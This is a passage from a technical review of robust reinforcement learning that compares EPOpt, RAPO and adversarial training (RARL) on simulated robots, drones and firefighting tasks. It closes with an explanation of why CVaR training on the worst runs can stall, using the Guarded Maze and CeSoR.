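Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the procedure on a hopper whose mass and friction lay far from the bulk of the initial distribution. After 5 episodes in the target, the policy's return passed 2,500, which roughly means hopping forward for a whole episode without falling. After 11 episodes they had a good policy. They report that TRPO, trained directly on the target from a random start, needs more than 20,000 episodes to reach that level. The comparison leaves out EPOpt's simulated rollouts, which is reasonable if simulations are easy to run. A bigger limitation is that the target was itself a simulator with the same two adjustable parameters, so the model could match it exactly. The sampling also needs more computation as the number of parameters grows, and it can miss the true parameters if the prior makes them very improbable.

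EPOpt uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to models that fit the data, and separately selects the worst outcomes for updating the policy. Neither step uses the other's criterion. The selection affects only the policy update, not the distribution over models. If it also changed that distribution, the algorithm would assign more and more probability to the robot being heavy simply because heavy robots are harder to control.

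### RAPO weights models and next states

RAPO, short for robust adversarial policy optimization, is the two-level algorithm of Kim and Sreenath. Its ensemble consists of K simulators that differ in mass, inertia, friction and motor strength. It also relies on a critic, a network that estimates the future return from any state. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Run the policy in one nominal simulator and store the states, actions and rewards.
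2. For each stored state and action, draw m next states from the ensemble, choosing simulators according to their current weights.
3. Value these next states with the critic, and average the values with weights proportional to exp(−η × value). A small network called AdvNet supplies the temperature η, which can differ for every state and action, and a KL budget limits it.
4. Update the policy and the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method. The learning target for each step is the reward plus the discounted average from step 3.
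5. Score the simulators. From a sample of stored states and actions, advance all K simulators by one step and average the critic's values of the next states that each one predicts.
6. Give simulator k a new weight proportional to its prior weight times exp(−β × score), and find β by bisection so that the divergence from the prior weights meets a second KL budget, κ.

Step 3 makes the learning pessimistic. Suppose the critic values four sampled next states at 10, 9, 8 and 3. Their plain average is 7.5. With η = 0.3, the weights become 0.08, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.66, and the average drops to about 5.0, so the policy learns to treat this action as risky. The paper is inconsistent about how to calculate this lower value. Its short description of the algorithm subtracts a term equal to the budget divided by η, which yields the weighted average of 5.0 when the budget is fully used. The detailed version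 omits the term, which would give 6.2 in this example. Anyone who reimplements RAPO has to choose between the two, and the detailed version is less pessimistic.

RAPO differs most from EPOpt in where it runs the policy. EPOpt runs it for whole episodes in light, heavy, slippery and sticky simulators. RAPO collects all of its experience in the nominal simulator and uses the others only to predict one step ahead. Its training therefore accounts for the risk that certain actions turn out badly, but gives the policy little practice in states that only a heavy robot would reach.

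The scores in step 5 are one-step measurements too. A motor that is slightly too weak barely changes the next state, though it may make a long run fail. Kim and Sreenath's theory gives each simulator its own value function, but the algorithm uses a single critic for all of them. A simulator therefore gets a bad score only if its first step leads to a state that the critic already gives a low value.

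With a fixed KL budget, only the relative spacing of the scores affects the weights, because bisection raises β until the budget is used up. Scores of 100.0, 100.1 and 100.2 produce exactly the same weights as scores of 50, 60 and 70. If the policy does about equally well in every simulator, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, but RAPO will still reweight the ensemble just as strongly. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores with moving averages, which should help. A fixed β would avoid the problem but would have to be retuned whenever the scale of the rewards changes.

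### What RAPO's ablation tests

Kim and Sreenath removed parts of RAPO to see which ones matter. They trained four variants on a simulated two-legged walker with physical parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their nominal values, then tested them between 0.5 and 1.5 times:

| Variant | Simulator weights | Next-state tilting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full RAPO | Updated each iteration | Temperature from AdvNet | Most stable returns outside the training range |
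| No reweighting | Fixed at the prior | Temperature from AdvNet | Close to full RAPO between 0.9 and 1.1, worse further out |
| No AdvNet | Updated each iteration | Temperature from a short numerical search | Less robust, with occasional dips |
| Neither | Fixed at the prior | None | Steepest drop outside the training range |

The ordering at the extremes was the same for three other simulated robots. The first and second rows differ only in whether the simulators are reweighted, so this is decent evidence that reweighting helps beyond the benefit of having varied simulators.

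The third row is harder to interpret. In the main description, this variant keeps next-state tilting but computes η by numerical search instead of with the network. Kim and Sreenath attribute its weaker results to the limit on search iterations. Under that description, the row compares two ways of computing η, and no variant in the experiment reweights simulators without tilting. It's also unclear how much computation AdvNet saves, since the detailed algorithm still corrects each of its predictions by bisection.

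Kim and Sreenath also plotted the critic's estimates across the whole parameter range during training. The estimates at the extremes rose over time with reweighting but stayed low without it. These estimates come from the critic after one simulated step, so they are weaker evidence than the measured returns. On all four robots, returns improved as the ensemble size K went from 4 to 16, but going from 16 to 32 changed the normalised score by no more than 0.02.

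### RARL trains the adversary

In EPOpt and RAPO, the adversary is a formula. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a neural network that applies forces to the robot's feet, one foot on the hopper and both on the walker. The policy and adversary networks both see the state at every step and act at the same time. The policy receives the reward, and the adversary receives its negative. Training alternates between them. The policy learns for a number of updates while the adversary is held fixed, and then the adversary learns while the policy is held fixed.

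Training alternates between the two networks because the ideal solution, an equilibrium where neither network can do better by changing alone, can be prohibitively hard to find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that, with neural networks, the objective is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) still uses the alternating scheme, applying it to small aircraft with PPO for both players.

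Pinto and colleagues connect their method to CVaR. An adversary that lowers the return steers the robot into runs from the bad tail. Its maximum force takes the place of α, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller tail. The analogy is useful, but no formula converts a force into a tail fraction. The equivalence between CVaR and altered models depends on limiting how much more likely any run can become, and capping the force does not set such a limit.

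The trained adversary can learn to apply well-timed pushes. None of the simulators in EPOpt or RAPO includes such pushes, so no weighting of them can produce one. In the pendulum task, where a cart has to balance a pole, the adversary learned to push an already tilted pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, which topples the pole unless the cart speeds up more. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could slow down to keep the pole balanced.

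On the other hand, pushing a robot differs from giving it a heavier torso. Pinto and colleagues argue that modelling errors act like extra forces, so that high friction resembles a push at the point of contact against the direction of motion. That seems right for an adversary that can apply forces to the foot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies adversaries that can only add to the policy's motor commands, and points out that they cannot reproduce large changes in mass or friction. With an ensemble, an engineer can include a model with a heavier torso by changing one number.

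Kim and Sreenath object that explicit adversaries search a limited set of disturbances, and that the true worst case may fall between the ones they try. They present exponential tilting as a way to cover the entire ambiguity set. That claim is too strong for a finite ensemble of deterministic simulators, because K simulators predict at most K next states for a given state and action. In their analysis, the gap left by a finite ensemble shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many simulators.

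### How a trained adversary becomes unstable

Alternating training can fail even in a system simple enough to work out by hand. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the state is a single number x that the controller should keep near zero. The controller and the adversary each respond in proportion to x, with gains K (here no longer the ensemble size) and L. Every step multiplies x by

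2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

and the system is stable as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1. At K = −4.6 with no adversary, it is 0.63, so the controller looks fine. Now freeze the controller and let the adversary learn. L rises, and once it passes about 2.5 the factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit. The objective does charge the adversary for its effort, but against this controller the damage outweighs the charge all the way to instability. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients and steps as small as 10⁻¹⁰, so neither noise nor haste explains the failure.

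Starting from a better controller does not fix the problem. At K = −6.6, the adversary settles at L = −2.56 and the system remains stable. But when the adversary is then frozen and the controller learns, K drifts until the system becomes unstable. This happens because the controller minimizes an objective that subtracts the penalty on the adversary's effort. A frozen adversary pushes harder as x grows, so the controller can lower its objective by letting x grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that training works if it solves fully for the adversary's best response before each small controller update. Their proof covers only linear systems and requires the controller to start out stable against its own worst-case disturbance.

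A policy can also overfit to a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that has to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall over when the wind stops. Their experiments confirmed that new adversaries could exploit policies trained against a single one. Policies resisted new adversaries better when the researchers trained a population of adversaries from different random starting points and drew one at random for each rollout. They expected diminishing returns from larger populations because each adversary would get less training. An ensemble with moderate weights spreads the policy's training in a similar way from the start.

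An adversary can also be too strong. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the policy from completing the task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful attack is easier to learn than stable control. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) raises the related concern of realism, noting that earlier methods assume somebody has already restricted the adversary to plausible conditions.

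Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. Under ordinary adversarial training, their simulated walker spent much of its time slumped and barely moving, in states that provide little useful data for learning to walk. They then varied the adversary's strength according to how unstable the robot already was. In risky states, weakening the attacks led to higher returns than leaving them unchanged, while strengthening them made training much worse. On the running task, their full method scored 300 against a freshly trained adversary, compared with 258 for RARL. The standard deviations over five training runs are about 50, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

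Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower of their value estimates to guard against overestimation. Wu and colleagues also found that adversarial disturbances make the two estimates diverge, so the lower one becomes systematically too low.

Weighting formulas have milder versions of some of these problems. They also respond to the current policy, so training could swing back and forth. For example, practice with heavy robots may make light ones the worst case, and the weights would then shift to the light ones. But a formula cannot put the robot in states that the simulators would not produce, and a KL budget limits how far the weights can swing. RAPO still depends on a critic, whose errors affect both of its sets of weights.

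### From varied simulators to learned models

EPOpt and RAPO both obtained their results with physics simulators whose parameters an engineer had varied. Rajeswaran and colleagues would eventually like to replace the simulator entirely with learned models. These would be Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights, adapted with limited data from the real system. Kim and Sreenath also leave ensembles built from real-world data, and a combination with Dyna-style rollouts, to future work.

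With learned models, EPOpt would need rollouts of up to 1,000 steps in each ensemble member. That is long enough for small prediction errors to accumulate into a failure that would not occur in the real system, and the tail selection would then pick that rollout for training. RAPO would need only one-step predictions from each member, starting from states the nominal simulator has already visited. RAPO therefore looks easier to adapt to learned models, although either the real system or another learned model would still have to serve as the nominal simulator.

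## How much robustness is gained, and at what cost in ordinary conditions?

On a simulated hopping robot, EPOpt's tail weighting more than doubled the return in bad conditions but lowered the average return by 5%. RAPO's published results look even better, with almost no loss in ordinary conditions. Other tests were less favourable. In an independent comparison, ordinary training on varied simulators mostly did better than EPOpt. All of this evidence comes from hand-built simulators.

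### EPOpt's sweep of α

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hopper policies with eight values of α and tested them on a grid of physical parameters. Each policy had 200 training iterations, the first 100 at α = 1 and the rest at the chosen value. For comparison, they also trained a policy on one simulator with the most likely parameters. These are six of their nine results:

| Training | Rollouts kept per iteration | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
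| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One simulator | 240 | 1710 | 1323 | 414 | 352 |
| Ensemble, α = 1 | 240 | 3224 | 3461 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.5 | 120 | 3122 | 3430 | 1196 | 984 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.2 | 48 | 3097 | 3362 | 1833 | 1527 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.1 | 24 | 3063 | 3286 | 2848 | 1618 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.05 | 12 | 2889 | 2939 | 2633 | 1662 |

A return of 2,500 roughly means hopping for a whole episode without falling, so the percentiles also give a rough failure rate. With one simulator, between half and three quarters of the test results were below 2,500. With the ensemble, between a quarter and a half were below it at α = 1, and only 5 to 10% were at α = 0.1.

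Most of the improvement in the mean, from 1710 to 3224, comes from training on varied simulators with every rollout weighted equally. Worst-case weighting then lowers the mean slightly but greatly improves the lower tail, though not steadily. At α = 0.5 both the mean and the 10th percentile are lower than at α = 1, and about two thirds of the total gain in the 10th percentile comes between α = 0.2 and α = 0.1. The published table shows the spread across test conditions but not across repeated training runs. Chance variation in training may therefore explain some of the unevenness, which makes the overall trend more trustworthy than any single row.

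Going from α = 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the mean by 6% and the 10th percentile by 8%, and raised the 5th percentile by only 44 points. One likely reason is that each update now uses 12 rollouts instead of 24, which makes the average gradient about 40% noisier. Another is that training on the worst 5% of cases makes the policy more cautious, and therefore slower in the other cases. The median fell by 11%, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrank to 450 points, compared with 2,250 at α = 1, which suggests a slower, steadier gait. The sweep can't separate these two explanations. Training at α = 0.05 with 480 rollouts per iteration would, because each update would again use 24 rollouts, so any remaining losses could be attributed to caution.

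The mean includes both easy and hard conditions, so it somewhat understates the loss in the easy ones. At α = 0.05 the mean is 10% below its value at α = 1, but the 90th percentile is 14% below. At α = 0.1 the losses are 5% and 6%. In a separate test that changed only the torso mass, Rajeswaran and colleagues saw almost no loss relative to policies trained for a single mass. Those single-mass policies fell over when the mass was even slightly different.

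### A torso mass that never varied in training

Real systems also differ from their simulators in ways that nobody thought to vary in training. To imitate this, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy at α = 0.1 on hoppers that varied as before in friction, joint damping and joint inertia but all had a torso mass of 6, then tested it on lighter and heavier hoppers. The policy coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when mass also varied in training.

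The equivalence between CVaR and altered models does not predict this, since no reweighting of these simulators can produce a heavy torso. A plausible explanation is that a gait with enough margin for slippery ground and stiff joints also has some margin for extra weight. This gives no reason to expect similar robustness to faults that affect the robot very differently, such as a delayed sensor.

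The experiment also doesn't show how much the weighting contributed. Its baseline is a policy trained on a single simulator, also with a mass of 6. A policy trained on the same ensemble at α = 1 would have been a more useful comparison, because the variety of simulators alone may account for the gain.

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) trained PPO and A2C, another common policy-gradient method, on six simulated control tasks, with and without EPOpt's selection step. They tested the policies on parameters inside the training range and on more extreme ones outside it. Overall, the ordinary algorithms generalised better than the EPOpt versions. EPOpt helped only when it was combined with PPO and one of the two network architectures, on tasks with continuous actions. In that case, it helped both inside and outside the training range.

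This suggests that a gain on the hopper may not carry over to another task, or even to another network on the same task. It doesn't contradict the original result, because hopping is a task with continuous actions. It is also consistent with the table above, where simply varying the simulators raised the mean the most.

### RAPO inside and outside its training range

Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with plain PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, EPOpt and RARL, using the same number of rollouts and network size for each. They used the walker and the parameter ranges from the ablation (0.8 to 1.2 in training, 0.5 to 1.5 in testing), and scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time in steps of 0.1. Each setting had five policies, trained from different random seeds.

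Inside the training range, RAPO's returns stayed close to PPO's. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, and randomisation slowed the decline but did not prevent it. RARL was unstable and EPOpt conservative, while RAPO's returns fell only modestly, even at the extremes. RAPO also had the highest returns outside the range on three other simulated robots, although the methods were closer together on the four-legged ant.

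At the nominal setting, RAPO occasionally did better than PPO, which is odd for a method that is supposed to trade ordinary performance for robustness. Kim and Sreenath think that exponential tilting makes the updates steadier. With five seeds, the occasional better result could also be luck. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that robustness and performance in the training environment usually trade off, but that in some settings the two improve together. RAPO certainly needs more computation per step than PPO, since it evaluates a whole ensemble.

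The sweeps are less demanding than they look. Friction has no effect on returns at scales of 1.0 and above, so three of the six friction settings outside the training range don't test robustness. The sweeps also change only one parameter at a time, so they never test combinations such as a heavy robot with weak motors on a slippery floor.

The benchmark *RobustRLlib* includes neither EPOpt nor RAPO, but it gives an idea of how much combined changes matter. Its strongest method trained by interaction and its strongest trained on fixed data both fell below half of their nominal scores when exposed to several kinds of change at once. Across 220 test configurations, robust methods as a group beat standard ones by 10.3 points on a normalised scale under the mildest changes. Their advantage was smallest, at 5.1 points, under the most severe changes, where robustness is most needed.

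### The payload flights

For a harder test, Kim and Sreenath used a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that carries a load on a flexible cable and has to move the load along a looping path. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The shifted test used a load of 0.5 kg on a cable of 1 m, and doubled the range of the random forces and torques. The drone itself weighs only 0.28 kg, so this is a severe change. The errors are root-mean-square distances between the load and its intended path:

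| Method | Error, ordinary conditions (cm) | Crashes, shifted conditions | Error, shifted conditions (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 7.5 | 40% | 18.2 |
| PPO with randomisation | 7.8 | 12% | 14.6 |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 16% | 13.9 |
| RARL | 8.4 | 25% | 15.2 |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 0% | 9.4 |

RAPO's error is 0.1 cm higher than PPO's in ordinary conditions, but it has by far the best results in shifted ones. EPOpt performs poorly. Like plain randomisation, it trains on varied simulators, so the difference between their results roughly shows the effect of EPOpt's tail selection. Selection raised the error by 1.3 cm in ordinary conditions, lowered it by 0.7 cm in shifted ones and did not reduce crashes.

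But the error columns cover only successful flights. A flight counts as a crash if the drone touches the ground, tilts by more than 60 degrees or strays more than a metre from its target. The average error therefore leaves out the worst flights, and it leaves out the most flights for the worst policies. PPO's 18.2 cm is an average over only the 60% of flights it completed.

The two columns can be combined by counting each crash as an error of 100 cm, an arbitrary value that matches the one-metre limit. The errors in shifted conditions then become about 51 cm for PPO, 25 for randomisation, 28 for EPOpt, 36 for RARL and 9 for RAPO, which puts EPOpt behind randomisation. If PPO and EPOpt never crash in ordinary conditions, EPOpt has a lower overall error than PPO only when shifted conditions make up more than about 6% of flights. Since a real crash may destroy the drone, a higher value would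 be reasonable and would lower this threshold.

According to the table's caption, the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 flights can only give multiples of 5%, so the reported 12% and 16% are impossible. A hundred flights per method, for example 20 for each of five training seeds, would allow every figure in the column, but this explanation is a guess.

The number of flights makes a large difference to what the zero means. A policy with a true crash rate p gets through n independent flights without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

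p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If RAPO flew 20 times without crashing, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its crash rate would be 13.9%, so its true rate could be as high as the 12% for randomisation. If randomisation had crashed in 3 of 20 flights, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time between two equally safe policies. With 100 flights each, a split of 0 and 12 crashes would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, and the upper limit for RAPO would be 3%. RAPO's advantage over plain PPO is convincing with either number of flights.

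### A bound on the loss

Kim and Sreenath also prove a limit on how much a policy's value can drop between the nominal model and the worst model in the ambiguity set. Value here means expected discounted return. Let b be the KL budget that the adversary can spend on each transition, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then, for any fixed policy,

0 ≤ nominal value − worst-case value ≤ γ√(2b) / (1 − γ)²

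The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that an adversary limited to a KL divergence of b can move at most √(b/2) of the probability from good next states to bad ones. (The published bound is looser than this by a factor of two.) One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible difference in value between two states. The other appears because the adversary can shift probability at every step.

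The bound compares two models for one policy, so we need a short further argument to find how much robust training reduces performance in ordinary conditions. Let R be the policy with the highest worst-case value and N the policy with the highest nominal value.

1. R's nominal value is at least as high as its own worst-case value.
2. R's worst-case value is at least as high as N's, because R is the best policy by that measure.
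3. N's worst-case value lies below N's nominal value by no more than the bound.

So choosing R over N costs at most γ√(2b) / (1 − γ)² in nominal value. Quadrupling the budget doubles this limit.

The argument assumes sa-rectangularity, meaning that the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. It also assumes that training finds R, which is not guaranteed when PPO trains a neural network on a finite ensemble.

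Even where the assumptions hold, the limit is usually too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.01 per step, it allows a loss of 1,400, although no policy can have a value above 100. The limit drops below 100 only when the budget is below about 0.00005. The formula gives some idea of how the possible loss grows with the budget, but finding the actual loss requires training policies and measuring their returns.

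### Conditions that no policy can handle

Sometimes the controller isn't the problem. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained PPO policies to coordinate ten firefighting aircraft in a hand-built simulator. Every ten minutes, the policy assigns each aircraft a tactic, such as protecting urban areas or building a line around the fire. The easier of the two training scenarios is based on the Palisades fire in California in January 2025, and the harder one is an invented fire in the Pyrenees. Every policy then faced the same 1,000 simulated fires in each scenario. The table gives the share of fires that did not escape the region:

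| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

Training only on the Pyrenees resembles an extreme version of worst-case weighting, which the study doesn't use, because it puts all the weight on the harder condition. The resulting policy contained two and a half times as many Pyrenees fires as one trained only on Palisades, but its containment rate on Palisades was 2.6 percentage points lower. A policy trained on both scenarios, with equal numbers of decision steps from each, avoided that loss. On a damage score where 1 means no damage, it matched the Palisades policy on Palisades (0.973 against 0.972) and the Pyrenees policy on the Pyrenees (0.018 against 0.017).

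Still, 845 of the 1,000 Pyrenees fires escaped under the policy trained for them. Çetinkaya and colleagues say that the fleet is too small for this scenario and that some fires may be impossible to contain with any tactics.

They also tested the policies without retraining in weather that was 5 °C hotter, drier and 20% windier. On Palisades, the jointly trained policy's lead over the better of the two simple baselines grew from 0.113 to 0.232. In the Pyrenees, where ordinary weather was already too much for the fleet, its lead shrank from 0.106 to 0.039. In mild weather on Palisades, every policy scored between 0.995 and 0.996, and random tactics did as well as any. Training made the most difference between these extremes, where tactics could still determine whether a fire escaped.

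Worst-case weighting can distort the choice of policy, because the fires with the lowest returns may be ones that no tactic can influence. In an invented example, policy A returns 100 in ordinary conditions and −51 in a hopeless case, while policy B returns 60 and −50. Choosing by the lowest return selects B, which gives up 40 points in ordinary conditions to gain one in the hopeless case.

Measuring each policy against the best achievable result in each condition avoids this. If the best possible returns are 100 and −50, A is never more than 1 point short, while B is up to 40 short. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) takes this approach and limits the loss in every model separately, on the grounds that both the average and the worst case can favour a policy that is far from optimal in some model. This requires knowing the best achievable return in each model,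 which for neural-network policies may mean a separate training run for each one. Çetinkaya and colleagues instead compare each policy with the best of the five they tested, which needs less computation but doesn't show whether another policy would have done much better.

### Choosing the weighting strength

In practice, choosing α, β or a KL budget means training policies at several values and comparing them. It helps to plot each policy's mean return against its tail return. On the hopper, with the 10th percentile as the tail measure, this rules out α = 0.5, which has a worse mean and tail return than α = 1, and α = 0.05, which is worse than α = 0.1 on both. With the 5th percentile, α = 0.05 would not be ruled out, so it is best to pick the tail measure before looking at the results.

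Choosing α from the plot depends on how much tail performance matters relative to mean return. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.1 lowers mean return by 161 points and raises the 10th percentile by 1,494 points. This is worthwhile for anyone who values a one-point gain at the 10th percentile more than a loss of about 0.11 points in the mean. It may not be worthwhile for a toy robot that falls on a mat. If enough computing time is available, the sweep should also keep the number of retained rollouts constant, so that small values of α don't look worse just because their updates are noisier.

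Packer and colleagues distinguish between test conditions with default parameters, with random parameters from the training range, and with more extreme parameters from outside it. Reporting results separately for each shows any loss of performance in ordinary conditions, which a single average can hide. It is also safer to choose α on one set of held-out conditions and report the results on another, because the best of eight settings on any one set is probably ahead partly by luck.

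*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reports an experiment in controlling a pendulum whose motor sometimes pushes in the wrong direction. This happens 10% of the time in nominal conditions, and the ambiguity set extends to 25%. The experiment covers probabilities from zero to above 25%. For each of ten training seeds, it compares a robust policy with a matching non-robust one over 100 episodes, using the same random events for both. The differences are small at 0% and 5%. At 25%, one version of the robust method scores 129 points higher than the non-robust one (95% confidence interval: 95 to 164).

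Both policies are tested on the same random events, so neither gets an easier set of episodes. The confidence interval treats each seed as one observation, which is right for judging a training method because each new training run produces a new policy. A thousand more episodes with the same ten policies would not make up for having only ten. Someone about to deploy one particular policy instead needs many episodes with that policy.

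For rare failures, "a large number" is often more than researchers run. The formula from the payload flights gives these limits for a policy that has not failed at all:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test needs about 900 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one fails in 5% of runs and the other in 2.5%. Testing both policies on the same random events can reduce that number. In the Palisades results, the policy trained on Palisades beat the one trained on the Pyrenees by 0.029 on the damage score over 1,000 shared fires, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.013 to 0.045. With 20 fires, the expected number of escapes would have been 0.4 for one policy and 0.9 for the other, and the test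 would almost certainly not have detected the difference.

Tail averages run out of data in the same way. With 20 test runs, the worst 5% is a single run.

These limits also depend on the choice of test conditions. RAPO's record of no crashes applies to flights with a heavy load on a long cable. If these make up 1% of the drone's flights, even a 14% crash rate in them would add only 0.14 percentage points to the overall crash rate. Crashes in ordinary flights could easily matter more.

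## Why can training only on the worst samples stop a policy from learning?

An algorithm that trains only on the worst 5% of runs discards the successful ones. If the remaining runs all fail in the same way, comparing them doesn't show what would work better. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success. In their maze experiment, standard CVaR training never learned a safe route that up to half of its training runs had taken. Remedies either start with all the runs and gradually narrow the selection, or keep using every run in some altered form.

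### How the gradient becomes zero

The standard method is the CVaR policy gradient, which Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. From a batch of N runs with returns Gᵢ, it estimates

gradient = 1/(αN) × Σ (Gᵢ − q) × Dᵢ, summed over the runs with Gᵢ ≤ q

Here q is the α-quantile of the batch, and Dᵢ is the change to the policy's parameters that would make the actions in run i more likely. Since Gᵢ − q is never positive, the update never directly reinforces a success.

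Now suppose 100 of 400 runs tie for the lowest return, −32. With α = 0.05, the worst 20 runs determine q, so q is also −32. Each tied run scores −32 − (−32) = 0, and the sum leaves out the other 300 runs because their returns are above q. The gradient is therefore zero, and the policy doesn't change. Ordinary training would compare all 400 runs with their average and reinforce the actions in the better ones.

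Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat stretch at the bottom a tail barrier. Let β be the share of runs on it (unrelated to the β of exponential tilting). They prove that if β is larger than α, the probability of escaping at any point in the next n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The proof goes as follows:

1. Each run lands on the barrier with probability β, so a batch has βN such runs on average.
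2. The gradient can differ from zero only if fewer than αN runs land there, because only then does q rise above the barrier.
3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, puts the probability of such a batch at no more than exp(−2N(β − α)²).
4. In any other batch the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the next batch faces the same odds. Over n updates, the probability of escape is at most n times the probability for one.

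For N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the exponent is −32, so the probability of escape is below 10⁻⁷ even over a million updates. A larger batch makes escape less likely because the fraction of runs that land on the barrier varies less from batch to batch. A smaller batch makes it slightly more likely, but with 40 runs, escape still requires fewer than 2 to land on the barrier, which happens in about one batch in 7,000.

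The theorem requires exact ties, which are common when rewards come in fixed amounts, such as one point per step. A building's energy penalty varies continuously, so it would rarely produce ties. But if the worst returns are nearly equal, their scores are close to zero and learning is very slow.

Exponential tilting should be less vulnerable because it gives every run some weight. Suppose 90% of runs return −32 and 10% return 2. With a tilting strength of 0.1, following the gradient of the tilted objective is equivalent to scoring failures at about −1.1 and successes at about +9.6, which strongly reinforces the successes. This result comes from the formula, and none of the experiments below tests it.

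### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a hand-built maze of 8 by 8 cells. Each run starts at a random point in the lower left quarter. The policy moves up, down, left or right, with some noise in each step. It loses one point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching the goal.

The short route to the goal crosses a guarded zone. A guard is there in 20% of runs and charges a random fee that averages 32 points. The policy can't tell beforehand whether a guard will be there. The average loss per crossing is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, which is less than the points lost to the extra steps on the long route, so the short route has the higher mean return. But the fees follow an exponential distribution, so in the worst 5% of crossings they exceed 44 points and average about 76.

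| Training method | What the policy learned | Mean return | Average of worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy gradient | Short route | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | Avoids the guard, never reaches the goal | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | Long route | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR method trained on batches of 400 runs with α = 0.05. At first, about 70% of runs took the short route and 10% happened to take the long one. Only runs with heavy fees could return less than −32, so the method learned to avoid the guard. As it did, the share of runs on the long route rose to as much as 50% around the 15th update.

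A run that reaches the goal by the long route returns far more than −32, so none of these runs entered the worst 20. After about the tenth update, the worst 20 runs in most batches had all reached neither the guard nor the goal. Each returned −32, and the gradient was zero. The policy still drifted for a while because the optimiser, Adam, carries momentum over from earlier updates, but those updates had been pushing the policy towards the barrier. In the 30th batch, about 90% of runs returned −32.

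The final policy, staying put, has a better tail than the short route (−32 against −63), so the method improved on that route by its own measure. But it missed another route that is better than staying put by 25 points in the tail and 34 on average.

Distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean, had the same problem. When Greenberg and colleagues adapted one such algorithm to maximise CVaR, its mean and tail average also both ended at −32.

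### Separating harsh conditions from bad actions

A run in the maze can have a low return because a guard charged a heavy fee or because the policy wandered without reaching the goal. The fee is a harsh condition that a robust policy should prepare for. Wandering is a bad choice of actions, best corrected by comparing it with better choices. Selecting runs by return alone mixes these two kinds of runs, and in the maze, runs with bad actions eventually make up the whole tail.

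CeSoR, the remedy that Greenberg and colleagues propose, handles them separately. It makes the conditions harsher while keeping the successful runs in the training batch, at least early on. The name stands for cross-entropy soft risk. "Soft risk" means that the tail fraction starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to its target over the first 80% of training. "Cross-entropy" refers to an established method for sampling rare events, which here learns which conditions lead to low returns. In the maze, one update goes like this:

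1. Draw the conditions for 80 runs from the original distribution, and for 320 runs from an adjustable one that starts out identical to it.
2. Run the policy under all 400 sets of conditions.
3. Give each of the 320 runs an importance weight, the probability of its conditions under the original distribution divided by their probability under the adjustable one. The other 80 runs have a weight of 1.
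4. Pick out the runs with low returns, typically the worst 20% at first, and refit the adjustable distribution to their conditions. The new guard probability is the weighted share of these runs with a guard, and the new average fee is their weighted average fee.
5. Apply the CVaR gradient with the current tail fraction, multiplying each run's score by its weight.

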